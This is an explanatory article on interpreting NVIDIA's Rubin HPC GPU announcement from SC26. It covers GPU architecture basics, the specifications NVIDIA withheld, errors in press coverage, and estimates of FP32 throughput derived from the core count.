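# NVIDIA's Rubin HPC GPU: How to Read the Specifications Announced at SC26

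## What a GPU specification describes, and the Rubin chip used as the baseline

Rubin HPC (high-performance computing) is a graphics processing unit (GPU) for scientific simulation. The American chip designer NVIDIA announced it on 16 November 2026 at SC26, a yearly supercomputing conference, and expects to make it available in 2028. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed the chip's memory, double-precision details, power or price, so anyone judging it now has to work from a core count and a few named features. That requires some knowledge of what the parts of a GPU do and a chip with a fuller specification to compare against. The obvious candidate is the Rubin GPU that NVIDIA began shipping in 2026, called "standard Rubin" here to distinguish it from Rubin HPC.

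### Cores and multiprocessors

A GPU applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which require roughly the same calculation for every pixel, but the design also suits weather models and neural networks.

NVIDIA's headline figure is given in CUDA cores, named after CUDA, the company's programming system for GPUs. Lecture notes from Louisiana State University (LSU, 2021) define a CUDA core as a functional unit that executes most types of instruction, including most arithmetic on integers and on 32-bit single-precision numbers (FP32). It is much smaller than a core in an ordinary processor, or CPU. Unlike a CPU core, it does not fetch its own instructions or keep its own place in a program. A scheduler sends it one operation at a time, such as multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and sends the same operation to the cores beside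 it.

A thread is one run of the program on its own item of data. The scheduler issues each instruction to a group of 32 threads, which NVIDIA calls a warp. The size has been 32 since the first CUDA hardware, according to Dillhoff's *CUDA Architecture*. If threads in a warp take different branches of the program, the warp runs both branches in turn, leaving part of the hardware idle. Standard Rubin, with 28,672 CUDA cores, is therefore closer to 896 processors (28,672 divided by 32) that each handle 32 numbers at a time than to 28,672 processors that can each run an unrelated program.

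CUDA cores come in blocks. NVIDIA calls the block a streaming multiprocessor, or SM, and repeats it many times across the chip. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* suggests thinking of each SM as a small GPU in its own right. Besides the CUDA cores, an SM holds:

- registers, which store the numbers that threads are working on at that moment (65,536 of them in NVIDIA's Ampere generation, or 256 kilobytes at four bytes each)
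- a local memory that threads in the same SM can share, and which doubles as a cache
- the warp scheduling hardware
- special function units for operations such as sines and exponentials
- Tensor Cores, in every architecture since Volta

According to IIT Kanpur, an SM in the Blackwell graphics chip GB202 has 128 CUDA cores in four clusters, each with its own scheduler. Each cluster therefore has 32 cores, one for each thread in a warp.

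When a program starts, the GPU splits the work into blocks of threads and assigns each block to an SM. An SM can run several blocks at once if it has enough registers and shared memory for them. A program that needs a lot of either per thread may therefore leave CUDA cores idle, and readers can't predict this from a specification that gives only the number of cores.

The core count also leaves out double-precision arithmetic, which works on 64-bit numbers (FP64). LSU and InformIT's *GPU Programming and Streaming Multiprocessors* both list FP64 hardware as a separate functional unit. NVIDIA can put many or few FP64 units beside the same number of CUDA cores. This omission matters for a simulation chip, because the one large number NVIDIA has published for Rubin HPC is a count of single-precision units.

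### What Tensor Cores add

A Tensor Core multiplies small matrices, meaning rectangular grids of numbers. Take a matrix *A* with *M* rows and *K* columns, and a matrix *B* with *K* rows and *N* columns. Each entry of their product is a sum along the dimension they share:

C<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i1</sub>B<sub>1j</sub> + A<sub>i2</sub>B<sub>2j</sub> + … + A<sub>iK</sub>B<sub>Kj</sub>

The product takes *M* × *N* × *K* multiplications and about as many additions. A CUDA core does these one pair at a time. A Tensor Core takes in a small tile of each matrix and computes all the products for that tile in one operation. If *K* is longer than the tile, the program repeats this in several passes along *K*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* explains, using NVIDIA's example, that standard Rubin covers twice as much of *K* per pass as Blackwell did, so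 a multiplication that took four passes now takes two.

Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which is why NVIDIA has devoted so much of its recent silicon to Tensor Cores. Some simulation codes also spend much of their time on it and can use Tensor Cores heavily, while others do little of it and depend on the ordinary arithmetic units and on how fast data reaches them. Buyers need to know which kind of code they run to judge how much a Tensor Core figure matters to them.

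### Dies, memory and the package

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package joins one or more dies and their memory into the component that a server maker installs. Current data-center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed next to the GPU dies, close enough for thousands of wires to connect them. A package's HBM capacity limits the size of the problem that the GPU can hold in its own memory. HBM bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of that memory, is specified separately.

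Different links connect these parts over different distances. In standard Rubin, NV-HBI connects the two GPU dies inside the package. NVLink connects one GPU to another, and a variant, NVLink-C2C, connects the GPU to the CPU.

NVIDIA uses two dies because lithography limits the size of a single die. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern from a mask, or reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer, then moves the wafer and exposes the next rectangle. The largest area it can print in one exposure is the reticle limit. For conventional extreme ultraviolet machines, a post on the SemiWiki forum, *Intel expects high NA stitching*, gives the rectangle as 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². People often round this to 800 mm².

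A designer who wants more silicon than that has to print it as separate dies and connect them. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes two ways to connect them. The dies can sit on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them, but an interposer this large needs several exposures that line up at the seams, which Intel calls complex and expensive. Alternatively, the manufacturer can embed small silicon bridges in the package, only where two dies meet. Intel prefers this second method, which it sells. Splitting a design also limits the damage from defects, because a flaw spoils one die instead of the entire processor.

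The limit is unlikely to rise soon. The newest "high-NA" machines print finer detail but halve the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 mm². The Dutch machine maker ASML is working with chip manufacturers on larger masks to offset this reduction. All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* gives the goal as roughly 800 mm², which would only bring the new machines back to about the field size of current ones.

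The word "GPU" has also become ambiguous now that packages can contain several dies. According to Lockwood, NVIDIA said in 2025 that it would count each large die as a GPU in its product names from the Rubin generation on, so a rack of 72 packages would have been called an "NVL144". In January 2026 it still called the rack NVL72. NVIDIA's current product pages count packages, so one standard Rubin GPU has two dies.

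### Simulation and the precision it needs

A simulation calculates how a system changes in many small steps. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each, and computes each cell's next values from its current ones and those of its neighbours, repeating this perhaps millions of times. Engineering codes model airflow or the stress in a metal part in a similar way, and often have to solve very large systems of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. NVIDIA also names genomic analysis and financial risk as targets for Rubin HPC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026), the company groups these programs together because they repeatedly fetch a few scattered values from a huge dataset and calculate with them.

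Every arithmetic step rounds its result to the digits available, and a long simulation feeds each rounded result into the next step. FP32 keeps about seven significant decimal digits and FP64 about sixteen. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A running total that climbs by ones therefore stops growing there. In FP64 this happens only at about nine quadrillion. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers also commonly causes trouble, because the matching digits cancel and leave mostly rounding error. Scientists have therefore tended to use FP64 by default, even where lower precision would have been enough for part of a calculation.

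Neural networks tolerate far less precise numbers because their output depends on the combined effect of many weights, and a small error in any one of them usually changes little. Shorter numbers also take less memory, less time to move and smaller circuits to multiply. NVIDIA's main format for AI on Rubin, NVFP4, uses four bits per value, enough for sixteen different patterns. Kyle Aubrey, a marketing director at NVIDIA, writes in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* that AI models can replace parts of a simulation and run very fast, sometimes with reduced precision, but that classical simulation remains essential for ground truth and final validation. In June 2026 NVIDIA was still advertising native FP64 as a reason to buy Rubin systems for science, though support for the format does not determine how fast a given chip runs it.

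### The configuration of standard Rubin

The main source for standard Rubin is NVIDIA's July 2026 article *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*. It covers everything in the table except the number of CUDA cores.

| Part | Standard Rubin | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPU dies | 2, both at the reticle limit | NVIDIA |
| Transistors | 336 billion | NVIDIA |
| SMs | 224 | NVIDIA |
| Tensor Cores | 896 | NVIDIA |
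| CUDA cores | 28,672 | TechSpot |
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM4 | NVIDIA |

The chip has 4 Tensor Cores per SM (896 / 224) and 128 CUDA cores per SM (28,672 / 224).

The second ratio, 128 cores per SM, is very probably right, but it is calculated from an unconfirmed core count. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* remarked that NVIDIA had not directly stated the number of general-purpose units, and TechSpot gives no source for its figure of 28,672. Someone may have calculated that figure by multiplying 224 by 128, in which case dividing it by 224 just returns the assumed 128. However, the ratio is the same in the Blackwell graphics chip and in the H100, from the Hopper generation before Blackwell, for which Dillhoff's course slides give 144 SMs and 18,432 cores.

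If the two dies are equal, each has 112 SMs, 14,336 CUDA cores and 168 billion transistors. The reticle limit is 858 mm² per die, so their combined area can be at most 1,716 mm². NVIDIA has not given the actual size, and HWCooling estimates around 800 mm² per die from that limit.

The Rubin GPU may also have more SMs on its dies than NVIDIA enables. Manufacturers often include spare blocks and switch some off, so that they can still use a die with a minor defect. Two commentators have tried to count the SMs in NVIDIA's diagrams, and they disagree. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, counts eight clusters, four on each die, some with 30 SMs and some with 26. Four of each would make the advertised 224, with no spares. HWCooling counts clusters of 30 and 32, for 124 SMs on each die and 248 in all, which would mean that NVIDIA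 disables 24 of them, or about one in ten. NVIDIA has confirmed neither count. A schematic is weak evidence of how many SMs a die contains, but the difference matters to anyone estimating a chip's physical size from its core count.

NVIDIA says that Rubin's HBM4 memory comes in stacks twelve dies high, and Mujtaba counts eight stacks of 36 GB, which gives the required 288 GB. NVIDIA's product page lists 12 "NVIDIA + HBM4 chips" per Rubin GPU without naming them. Eight stacks and two GPU dies account for ten. The other two are consistent with HWCooling's guess, based on photographs, that the package has two small extra dies for the external links.

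### Where Rubin HPC fits

Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, also has two GPU dies at the reticle limit, with 208 billion transistors by Aubrey's figures. Standard Rubin has 62% more in roughly the same area, so the gain must have come mostly from denser manufacturing. NVIDIA sells standard Rubin together with Vera, an 88-core CPU that feeds the GPUs data and coordinates their work. Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera make up what NVIDIA calls a superchip. A server node named NVL4, which the company promotes for scientific computing, has four GPUs and two Veras. Rubin HPC is a later addition to this Vera Rubin platform and will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores. It is separate from Rubin Ultra, a larger AI chip that NVIDIA originally planned with four dies and, TechSpot notes, has reportedly scaled back. NVIDIA has not said how many dies Rubin HPC will have, or whether it keeps 128 CUDA cores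 per SM.

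## What NVIDIA announced at SC26 and what it left out

NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC in a post on its blog on 16 November 2026, during the SC26 conference in Chicago, and promoted it separately on social media. TechSpot's article, ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026) and AiSeek's *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC, a GPU with More Than 50,000 CUDA Cores* (2026) describe the post in detail and agree on the list of features, so that list is fairly reliable.

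### What NVIDIA disclosed

NVIDIA says the chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores "on a single GPU" and calls this a record. "CUDA core" is NVIDIA's own term, so the record can only be over its other chips, which is how Lilly (2026) reads it in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*. The figure is a minimum, so the actual count could be 50,100 or 60,000.

NVIDIA calls Rubin HPC a "balanced design", meaning that it increases data movement along with computing power. Cores running simulation programs often sit idle while they wait for values from memory, so adding only cores would mostly add idle ones. Assessing the balance requires figures for both computing power and data movement, but NVIDIA has given a minimum core count and no figure for data movement.

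Part of this design is sparse data acceleration, which NVIDIA says keeps the cores supplied with data. TechSpot lists four kinds of routine that the company expects it to speed up:

- sparse matrix operations, on matrices in which most entries are zero
- stencil computations, which update each cell of a grid from the cells around it
- sorting
- reductions, which combine many values into one, such as a sum or a maximum

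NVIDIA has named these routines without describing the hardware that would accelerate them.

The chip will use seventh-generation NVLink to connect GPUs. NVIDIA did not give the link's bandwidth or describe its physical layer, meaning the wiring and signalling.

NVIDIA presents Rubin HPC as a new member of the Vera Rubin platform. According to ServerNews, NVIDIA describes the Rubin HPC server node as an NVL4 with the same arrangement of GPUs and Vera CPUs as the standard Rubin node, so planners have some idea of the system around the chip even without the chip's specifications. The node has four GPUs with at least 50,000 cores each, or at least 200,000 in total.

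The software is CUDA-X, NVIDIA's collection of libraries with ready-made, optimised versions of common algorithms, so programmers don't have to rewrite a sorting or matrix routine for each new chip. NVIDIA says that AI agents will also be able to call these libraries and that the combination will get them to results sooner, but it doesn't estimate how much sooner.

None of the accounts narrows the expected availability in 2028 to a quarter or half of the year.

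NVIDIA is aiming Rubin HPC at climate modelling, engineering simulation, genomic analysis and financial risk. Most coverage quotes Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, as saying, "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery." Buck added that Rubin HPC speeds up the simulations that agents use to test ideas and choose their next steps. His remarks explain why NVIDIA expects demand for the chip, but not how well it performs.

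### The claim of three times Blackwell's performance

NVIDIA published one performance figure. In a social media post that Lilly reproduces, the NVIDIA AI Infrastructure account introduced Rubin HPC as "delivering 3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", without specifying a workload.

The blog post apparently does not contain this figure. According to AiSeek, the announcement gives no numerical performance gain. Neither ServerNews nor *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions one, though both link to the blog post. This evidence is indirect, since AiSeek's article is a summary and the other two could have left the number out. Anyone who cites the claim should attribute it to the social media post.

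The "3x" is hard to interpret. NVIDIA could mean single-precision arithmetic, double-precision arithmetic, or the running time of a real simulation, and these can differ a great deal on the same chip. It could be comparing individual GPUs or whole nodes. "Blackwell" could mean the generation's graphics chips or its data-center GPU, though NVIDIA presumably means the latter.

NVIDIA's main performance claim for standard Rubin is more specific. In its article on that chip's architecture, NVIDIA promises up to ten times Blackwell's "agentic throughput per unit of energy", a measure of how much work AI agents get done for a given amount of electricity. Jon Peddie Research's *rubin makes inference a rack probem* adds that the figure comes from an internal workload, a "2T" mixture-of-experts model, a type of neural network that uses only some of its parts for each input. Outsiders can't easily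 repeat an internal test, but they at least know what NVIDIA measured and that the result is an upper limit, which NVIDIA doesn't tell them about its Rubin HPC claim.

The Blackwell baseline also makes the claim less useful to buyers, who by 2028 will be comparing Rubin HPC with standard Rubin. If standard Rubin runs a program twice as fast as Blackwell, and Rubin HPC runs it three times as fast as Blackwell, as NVIDIA claims, then Rubin HPC is only 1.5 times as fast as standard Rubin. NVIDIA has published no direct comparison between the two.

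### What NVIDIA left out

The announcement omits most of what a supercomputing centre would normally ask about first:

- the capacity and bandwidth of the HBM
- speed in FP64, and even in FP32
- power consumption
- price
- the bandwidth of seventh-generation NVLink
- the number of dies
- the manufacturing process

Peddie, TechSpot and ServerNews each note several of these gaps. Wedelek (2026), in *Nvidia zapowiada Rubina dla naukowców*, reports that the only technical specifications NVIDIA revealed were the core count and support for NVLink 7. If so, NVIDIA also left out the clock speed and the numbers of SMs and Tensor Cores.

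Some of the missing details make others harder to estimate. The manufacturing process largely determines how many transistors fit on a die and how much power they draw. Without knowing the process, nobody can say with much confidence how large a chip with 50,000 cores would be, which makes it harder to work out the number of dies. Without the power figure, a centre with a fixed electricity supply can't tell how many of the chips it could run.

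NVIDIA has not said that Rubin HPC will keep standard Rubin's 288 GB of memory or its bandwidth, which Jon Peddie Research gives as up to 22 terabytes per second (TB/s), so planners can't assume that either figure applies. A chip with many more cores and a "balanced design" ought to have more bandwidth than that.

The missing FP64 figure has attracted the most attention. NVIDIA had been advertising native FP64 in Vera Rubin systems five months earlier, and at SC26 AMD was promoting a GPU with what TechSpot calls far stronger double-precision performance. NVIDIA may have left the figure out because it is weak, but it also withheld the memory size and the price, and some specifications may not be final two years before release.

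NVIDIA did not say how many dies the GPU has, so commentators have begun to offer their own estimates. In *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, Kampman (2026) infers from the core count that there are four. TechSpot also thinks several dies are likely, but notes that the picture NVIDIA released does not appear to show a multi-die design.

### Checking the press coverage

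NVIDIA published few numbers for Rubin HPC, so many of the numbers in articles about it come from other chips. Some of these are wrong, and simple checks catch several of the errors.

Deutscher lists 898 Tensor Cores for the standard Rubin. Every SM has the same number of Tensor Cores, so the total for 224 SMs must be a multiple of 224, and 898 is not. The correct number is 896, which Jon Peddie Research also gives. The error is a mistyped digit in an otherwise accurate article and would not affect any decision.

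Deutscher also makes a more serious error, giving the speed of the current version of NVLink as 3.6 terabits per second per graphics card. NVIDIA's figure for sixth-generation NVLink is 3.6 terabytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so a reader who used Deutscher's figure as a baseline would underestimate the link's speed by a factor of eight. NVIDIA's total of 260 TB/s for a rack of 72 GPUs is consistent with the terabyte figure, since 72 × 3.6 = 259.2.

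Lilly's figure for sixth-generation NVLink, 3 TB/s per GPU instead of 3.6, may not be another error. ServerNews describes 3.6 TB/s as the speed originally planned for that generation, so NVIDIA may have lowered it since. ServerNews also gives 3.6 TB/s as the speed of the seventh generation, but it bases this on earlier reports, not on the SC26 announcement. A planner should therefore check the date of any NVLink figure before using it.

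Other problems come from paraphrase. Deutscher defines sparse data as data with many zeros, such as a telescope image in which zeros stand for empty sky. This is a standard definition, and it fits sparse matrices, but it fits NVIDIA's other examples less well, since a program can sort a list or add up a column that has no zeros. NVIDIA describes values scattered across a large dataset, whether or not the values between them are zero. A buyer who relied on the narrower definition could wrongly rule out the feature for their own code. Deutscher also describes NVLink as connecting GPUs to CPUs, whereas NVIDIA's announcement concerns links between GPUs.

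NVIDIA's phrase "a single GPU" doesn't establish how many dies the Rubin HPC GPU has, because the company also calls the two-die standard Rubin a single GPU. Wedelek takes the phrase to mean a single piece of silicon, which NVIDIA's wording does not support. Headlines that put the cores on "one chip" are also ambiguous, because people use "chip" for both a die and a package.

Some claims have no visible source. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports that the chip has eight HBM sites (places for memory stacks) but does not explain where the number comes from. The writer may have counted them in NVIDIA's picture. Even if the number is correct, it would not give the memory capacity, which also depends on how much each stack holds.

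NVIDIA also announced several other products at SC26, and their figures are easy to mistake for Rubin HPC's. In a press release, NVIDIA (2026) describes a rack with more than 200 TB/s of memory bandwidth and reports that Vera delivered 1.9 times the performance in the company's tests. Both figures are for Vera CPUs. The rack holds 192 of them and is intended for simulations that do not run on GPUs. Deutscher reports NVIDIA's claim that a new CUDA-X library, cuPhoton.xBeam, cut the time for some telescope data analysis from a month to eight minutes. That speed-up is not evidence about Rubin HPC either, because customers can't buy the GPU yet.

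### Which claims have NVIDIA behind them

In the table, "stated" means the claim comes from NVIDIA, even if a publication relays it. "Reported" means a publication presents the claim as fact without tracing it to the announcement. "Inferred" means a commentator concluded it or it can be calculated from other figures.

| Claim about Rubin HPC | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 CUDA cores on a single GPU | Stated | NVIDIA's blog post, quoted by TechSpot |
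| Balanced design with sparse data acceleration | Stated | NVIDIA's blog post, via TechSpot |
| Seventh-generation NVLink | Stated, without a speed | NVIDIA's blog post, via TechSpot |
| Four GPUs and two Vera CPUs per node | Stated | NVIDIA's description, via ServerNews |
| Available in 2028 | Stated as an expectation | NVIDIA's blog post, via AiSeek |
| Three times the performance of Blackwell | Stated, without a workload | NVIDIA's social media post, via Lilly |
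| 3.6 TB/s per GPU over NVLink | Reported | ServerNews, from earlier reports |
| Eight HBM sites | Reported | HardverFokusz.hu, which gives no source |
| All cores on one piece of silicon | Reported | Wedelek, going beyond NVIDIA's wording |
| At least 74% more CUDA cores than standard Rubin | Inferred | TechSpot, from 50,000 / 28,672 |
| More than 200,000 CUDA cores per node | Inferred | Arithmetic, 4 × 50,000 |
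| Four dies | Inferred | Kampman, from the core count |

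## Working out throughput from the core count

NVIDIA gives a minimum of 50,000 CUDA cores for Rubin HPC, and standard Rubin has 28,672, so Rubin HPC has at least 74% more (50,000 / 28,672 = 1.744). TechSpot and Dobler (2026), in *Nvidia stellt Rubin HPC mit über 50.000 CUDA-Kernen vor*, both publish this percentage. Deutscher rounds the standard chip to "over 28,000" cores, and dividing by that figure gives 79%, which is slightly too high for a minimum. The true increase could be larger than either percentage. A chip with 60,000 cores, for example, would have 109% more than standard Rubin.

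If each Rubin HPC SM has 128 cores, as in standard Rubin, the GPU would need at least 391 SMs (50,000 / 128 = 390.6), compared with 224 in standard Rubin. An even number is more likely because NVIDIA lays out its SMs in pairs. With 392 SMs, the GPU would have 50,176 cores, exactly 75% more than standard Rubin. The estimates below use 50,176 cores.

### Estimating peak FP32

The peak single-precision speed of a GPU is:

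peak FP32 = CUDA cores × 2 operations × clock

The 2 comes from the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Each core can start one per clock cycle, and the industry counts it as two operations.

NVIDIA doesn't publish standard Rubin's clock speed, but NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack lists 130 TFLOPS of FP32 per GPU. Turning the formula around gives the clock that this figure implies:

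clock = 130 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (28,672 × 2) ≈ 2.27 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second, or 2.27 GHz

This result also helps confirm that standard Rubin has 128 cores per SM, a figure NVIDIA has not stated directly. If each of the 224 SMs had 64 cores, the chip would have to run at 4.5 GHz to reach 130 TFLOPS, and with 256 cores per SM it would need only 1.1 GHz. NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs run at around 2 GHz, so only 128 fits.

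If Rubin HPC ran at the same clock, its peak would be:

50,176 × 2 × 2.27 GHz ≈ 228 TFLOPS

An NVL4 node with four such GPUs would reach about 910 TFLOPS, compared with 520 for four standard Rubins. All of these Rubin HPC figures are calculated using an assumed clock speed.

The assumption about the clock could easily be wrong, since designers often slow a large chip down to save power. If the clock were 15% lower, at 1.93 GHz, peak throughput would fall to 193 TFLOPS. Rubin HPC would then have 75% more cores than standard Rubin but only 49% more peak throughput.

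NVIDIA might accept that loss because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. A circuit's switching power is roughly proportional to the clock multiplied by the square of the voltage. With 75% more cores at the same clock and voltage, total switching power would rise by 75%. If NVIDIA could cut both the clock and the voltage by 15%, each core would use 0.85<sup>3</sup> = 0.61 times as much power as before, and the total would rise by only about 7%. This is a best case, because circuits become unreliable below a certain voltage, and it ignores memory power. On the other hand, a newer manufacturing process could let NVIDIA keep the clock unchanged. A reasonable FP32 range for planning today is therefore roughly 190 to 230 TFLOPS, assuming the core count is close to the minimum.

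### Testing the claim of three times Blackwell

Testing NVIDIA's "3x" claim requires a specific Blackwell product as the baseline. The natural choice is the GPU in the GB200 NVL72, the rack that the Vera Rubin NVL72 replaces. NVIDIA lists the GB200 NVL72 at 5,760 TFLOPS of FP32, 2,880 TFLOPS of FP64 and 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The table shows each figure divided by 72 to give the value per GPU.

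| Measure | Blackwell (GB200) | Three times Blackwell | Standard Rubin | Standard Rubin / Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 80 TFLOPS | 240 TFLOPS | 130 TFLOPS | 1.6 |
| FP64 | 40 TFLOPS | 120 TFLOPS | 33 TFLOPS | 0.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 24 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |

The core count could explain the claim if NVIDIA means peak FP32. The estimate of 228 TFLOPS is 2.8 times the 80 TFLOPS of Blackwell in the GB200, which NVIDIA could have rounded to three. Reaching 240 TFLOPS, exactly three times the GB200's figure, would require about 53,000 cores at standard Rubin's clock, which is consistent with "more than 50,000". The ratio also depends on which Blackwell product is used for comparison. NVIDIA rates each GPU in the HGX B200, an eight-GPU board, at 75 TFLOPS, and 228 is 3.0 times that. At the 15% lower clock, however, Rubin HPC would reach only 2.4 times the GB200's figure,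 and it would need more than 62,000 cores to reach three times.

This match is weak evidence of what NVIDIA meant, because other readings can produce the same multiple. Memory bandwidth of 24 TB/s would also be three times Blackwell's, and only 25% more than standard Rubin's. The core count doesn't determine whether Rubin HPC will have that bandwidth.

If NVIDIA means FP64, extra cores alone can't account for the "3x" claim. Standard Rubin is slower than the GB200's Blackwell in FP64, and 75% more of the same SMs would bring it to about 58 TFLOPS, or 1.4 times Blackwell. To reach 120 TFLOPS, NVIDIA would have to put more double-precision hardware in each SM. The baseline probably isn't Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision of the chip, because NVIDIA cut its FP64 throughput to little more than 1 TFLOPS per GPU, and standard Rubin is already more than twenty times faster than that.

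NVIDIA might also mean the running time of actual simulations. Memory, NVLink, sparse data acceleration and better libraries would all affect that, so the core count could explain only part of the figure.

An AI benchmark is the least likely reading. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Rubin Is The Most Advanced AI Platform On The Planet* that standard Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell, with a headline speed of 50 PFLOPS (50,000 TFLOPS) in the four-bit NVFP4 format. The same chip is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell in FP32 and 0.8 times as fast in FP64, so a multiple without a named measurement could come from almost anywhere in that range.

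Readers who search for the source of the claim may also find an older one that looks the same. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* describes a system as "over three times faster than Blackwell", but that system is the standard Vera Rubin rack, then called NVL144, so the article doesn't support the claim about Rubin HPC.

### How NVIDIA has changed the number of cores per SM

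The estimate of 391 SMs assumes that NVIDIA keeps 128 FP32 lanes (CUDA cores) in each one. The number per SM has changed several times. It was 192 in the Kepler generation of 2012, and by 2016 NVIDIA had cut it to 64 in the P100, a data-center chip. The table continues from there, using NVIDIA's published counts except in the last row.

| Architecture | Example | SMs | FP32 lanes per SM | CUDA cores |
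|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | V100 | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Turing (2018) | RTX 2080 Ti | 68 | 64 | 4,352 |
| Ampere, data center (2020) | A100 | 108 | 64 | 6,912 |
| Ampere, graphics (2020) | RTX 3080 | 68 | 128 | 8,704 |
| Hopper (2022) | H100 | 132 | 128 | 16,896 |
| Rubin (2026) | Standard Rubin | 224 | 128 (inferred) | 28,672 |

The H100 row gives the version that NVIDIA sells for servers, which has 132 of the design's 144 SMs switched on.

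The two graphics cards in the table show that a core count can mislead. The RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 3080 both have 68 SMs, but the RTX 3080 has twice as many CUDA cores. In Volta and Turing, each SM had 64 lanes for FP32 and another 64 that handled only integers. For the Ampere graphics chips, NVIDIA redesigned the integer lanes to do either kind of arithmetic and began counting them as CUDA cores. These lanes can't do FP32 in any cycle when they are doing integer arithmetic. The RTX 3080 has a peak FP32 rate of 29.8 TFLOPS, compared with 13.4 for the RTX 2080 Ti, but reviewers found that games ran only about 30% faster on it.

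NVIDIA didn't make this change to the A100, its data-center chip of the same generation, so even chips with the same architecture name can have different numbers of lanes per SM. The data-center line moved to 128 lanes per SM with Hopper, so the H100 has 144% more cores than the A100 but only 22% more SMs.

NVIDIA could double the lanes per SM again for Rubin HPC, to 256. The chip would then need at least 196 SMs (50,000 / 256 = 195.3), which is fewer than standard Rubin has. The total would again be 50,176 cores, and the peak at 2.27 GHz would still be 228 TFLOPS because the formula doesn't depend on how the cores are grouped.

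The two designs would behave differently. If Rubin HPC kept Ampere's 65,536 registers per SM, each core would have 512 registers in an SM with 128 cores but only 256 registers in an SM with 256 cores, so programs that need many registers per thread would be more likely to leave cores idle in the larger SM. If the chip had 196 SMs that differed from standard Rubin's only in having 256 cores each, it would have 75% more arithmetic units than standard Rubin but 12.5% less shared memory and 12.5% less hardware for sending requests to main memory. At four Tensor Cores per SM, it would have 784 Tensor Cores, compared with 896 in standard Rubin and 1,568 in a chip with 392 SMs.

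128 lanes is the better guess of the two. NVIDIA has kept that number in its data-center chips since 2022, and Rubin HPC belongs to the same platform as standard Rubin. Doubling only the lanes would also fit badly with NVIDIA's description of a "balanced design". But NVIDIA could enlarge each SM's registers and memory hardware at the same time, and adding lanes takes less silicon than adding whole SMs. Estimates of how many dies the chip needs, such as Kampman's inference of four, usually start from the number of SMs, so they carry the same uncertainty.

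### What a peak figure can't say about a real program

AiSeek cautions that the core count does not measure how much faster any workload will run. The same applies to a TFLOPS figure calculated from it. The peak assumes that every core starts a fused multiply-add in every cycle, and few real programs come close. A program that only adds numbers gets one operation per instruction instead of two, so its limit on the estimated chip would be 114 TFLOPS.

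Programs also spend many of their instructions on things other than arithmetic. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector is a typical case. For each nonzero entry, a simple version of the program has to:

1. load the entry's value
2. load its column number
3. load the element of the vector that the column number points to
4. multiply the two values and add the product to a running total

Only the last of these steps counts towards TFLOPS. In an SM with one scheduler for every 32 lanes, each scheduler issues about one instruction per cycle, so the arithmetic can occupy at most a quarter of the cycles. That limits the program to 57 of the 228 TFLOPS even if it never waits for memory, and waiting for memory usually reduces throughput far more.

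A larger GPU also needs a larger problem to keep it busy. An SM in NVIDIA's data-center chips from Volta to Hopper can hold up to 2,048 threads at once, so it can run some while others wait for data. If Rubin keeps that limit, standard Rubin can hold about 459,000 threads and a chip with 392 SMs about 803,000. A simulation on a grid of 80 × 80 × 80 cells, with one thread per cell, uses 512,000 threads. That would fill standard Rubin but only 64% of the larger chip. Many programs run well without filling every thread slot, so the loss may be small, but a problem of fixed size probably won't speed up by the full 75%.

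NVIDIA's own claims for standard Rubin show how far simulation speed can depart from peak FP32. NVIDIA advertises up to four times Hopper's performance on scientific simulations for the NVL4 node, but standard Rubin's peak FP32 is only 1.9 times the 67 TFLOPS listed for the Hopper GPU in the Grace Hopper superchip. Memory bandwidth is a closer match, since Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is 3.9 times the 4.9 TB/s of the fastest Grace Hopper version. NVIDIA's product pages don't make clear whether the comparison is between single GPUs or between a four-GPU node and a single superchip. In the second case, the peak FP32 ratio would be 7.8, also far from four.

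A buyer can make a better estimate by measuring how much of a program's running time FP32 arithmetic actually limits. If that share is *p*, and Rubin HPC does this part 1.75 times as fast as standard Rubin and everything else at the same speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / 1.75)

For a program limited by arithmetic 80% of the time, the overall speedup is 1.52 times. At 30%, which is more typical of code that mostly waits for data, it is 1.15 times. Any larger gain on such code would have to come from faster memory, faster links or sparse data acceleration.

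## Inferring the die layout

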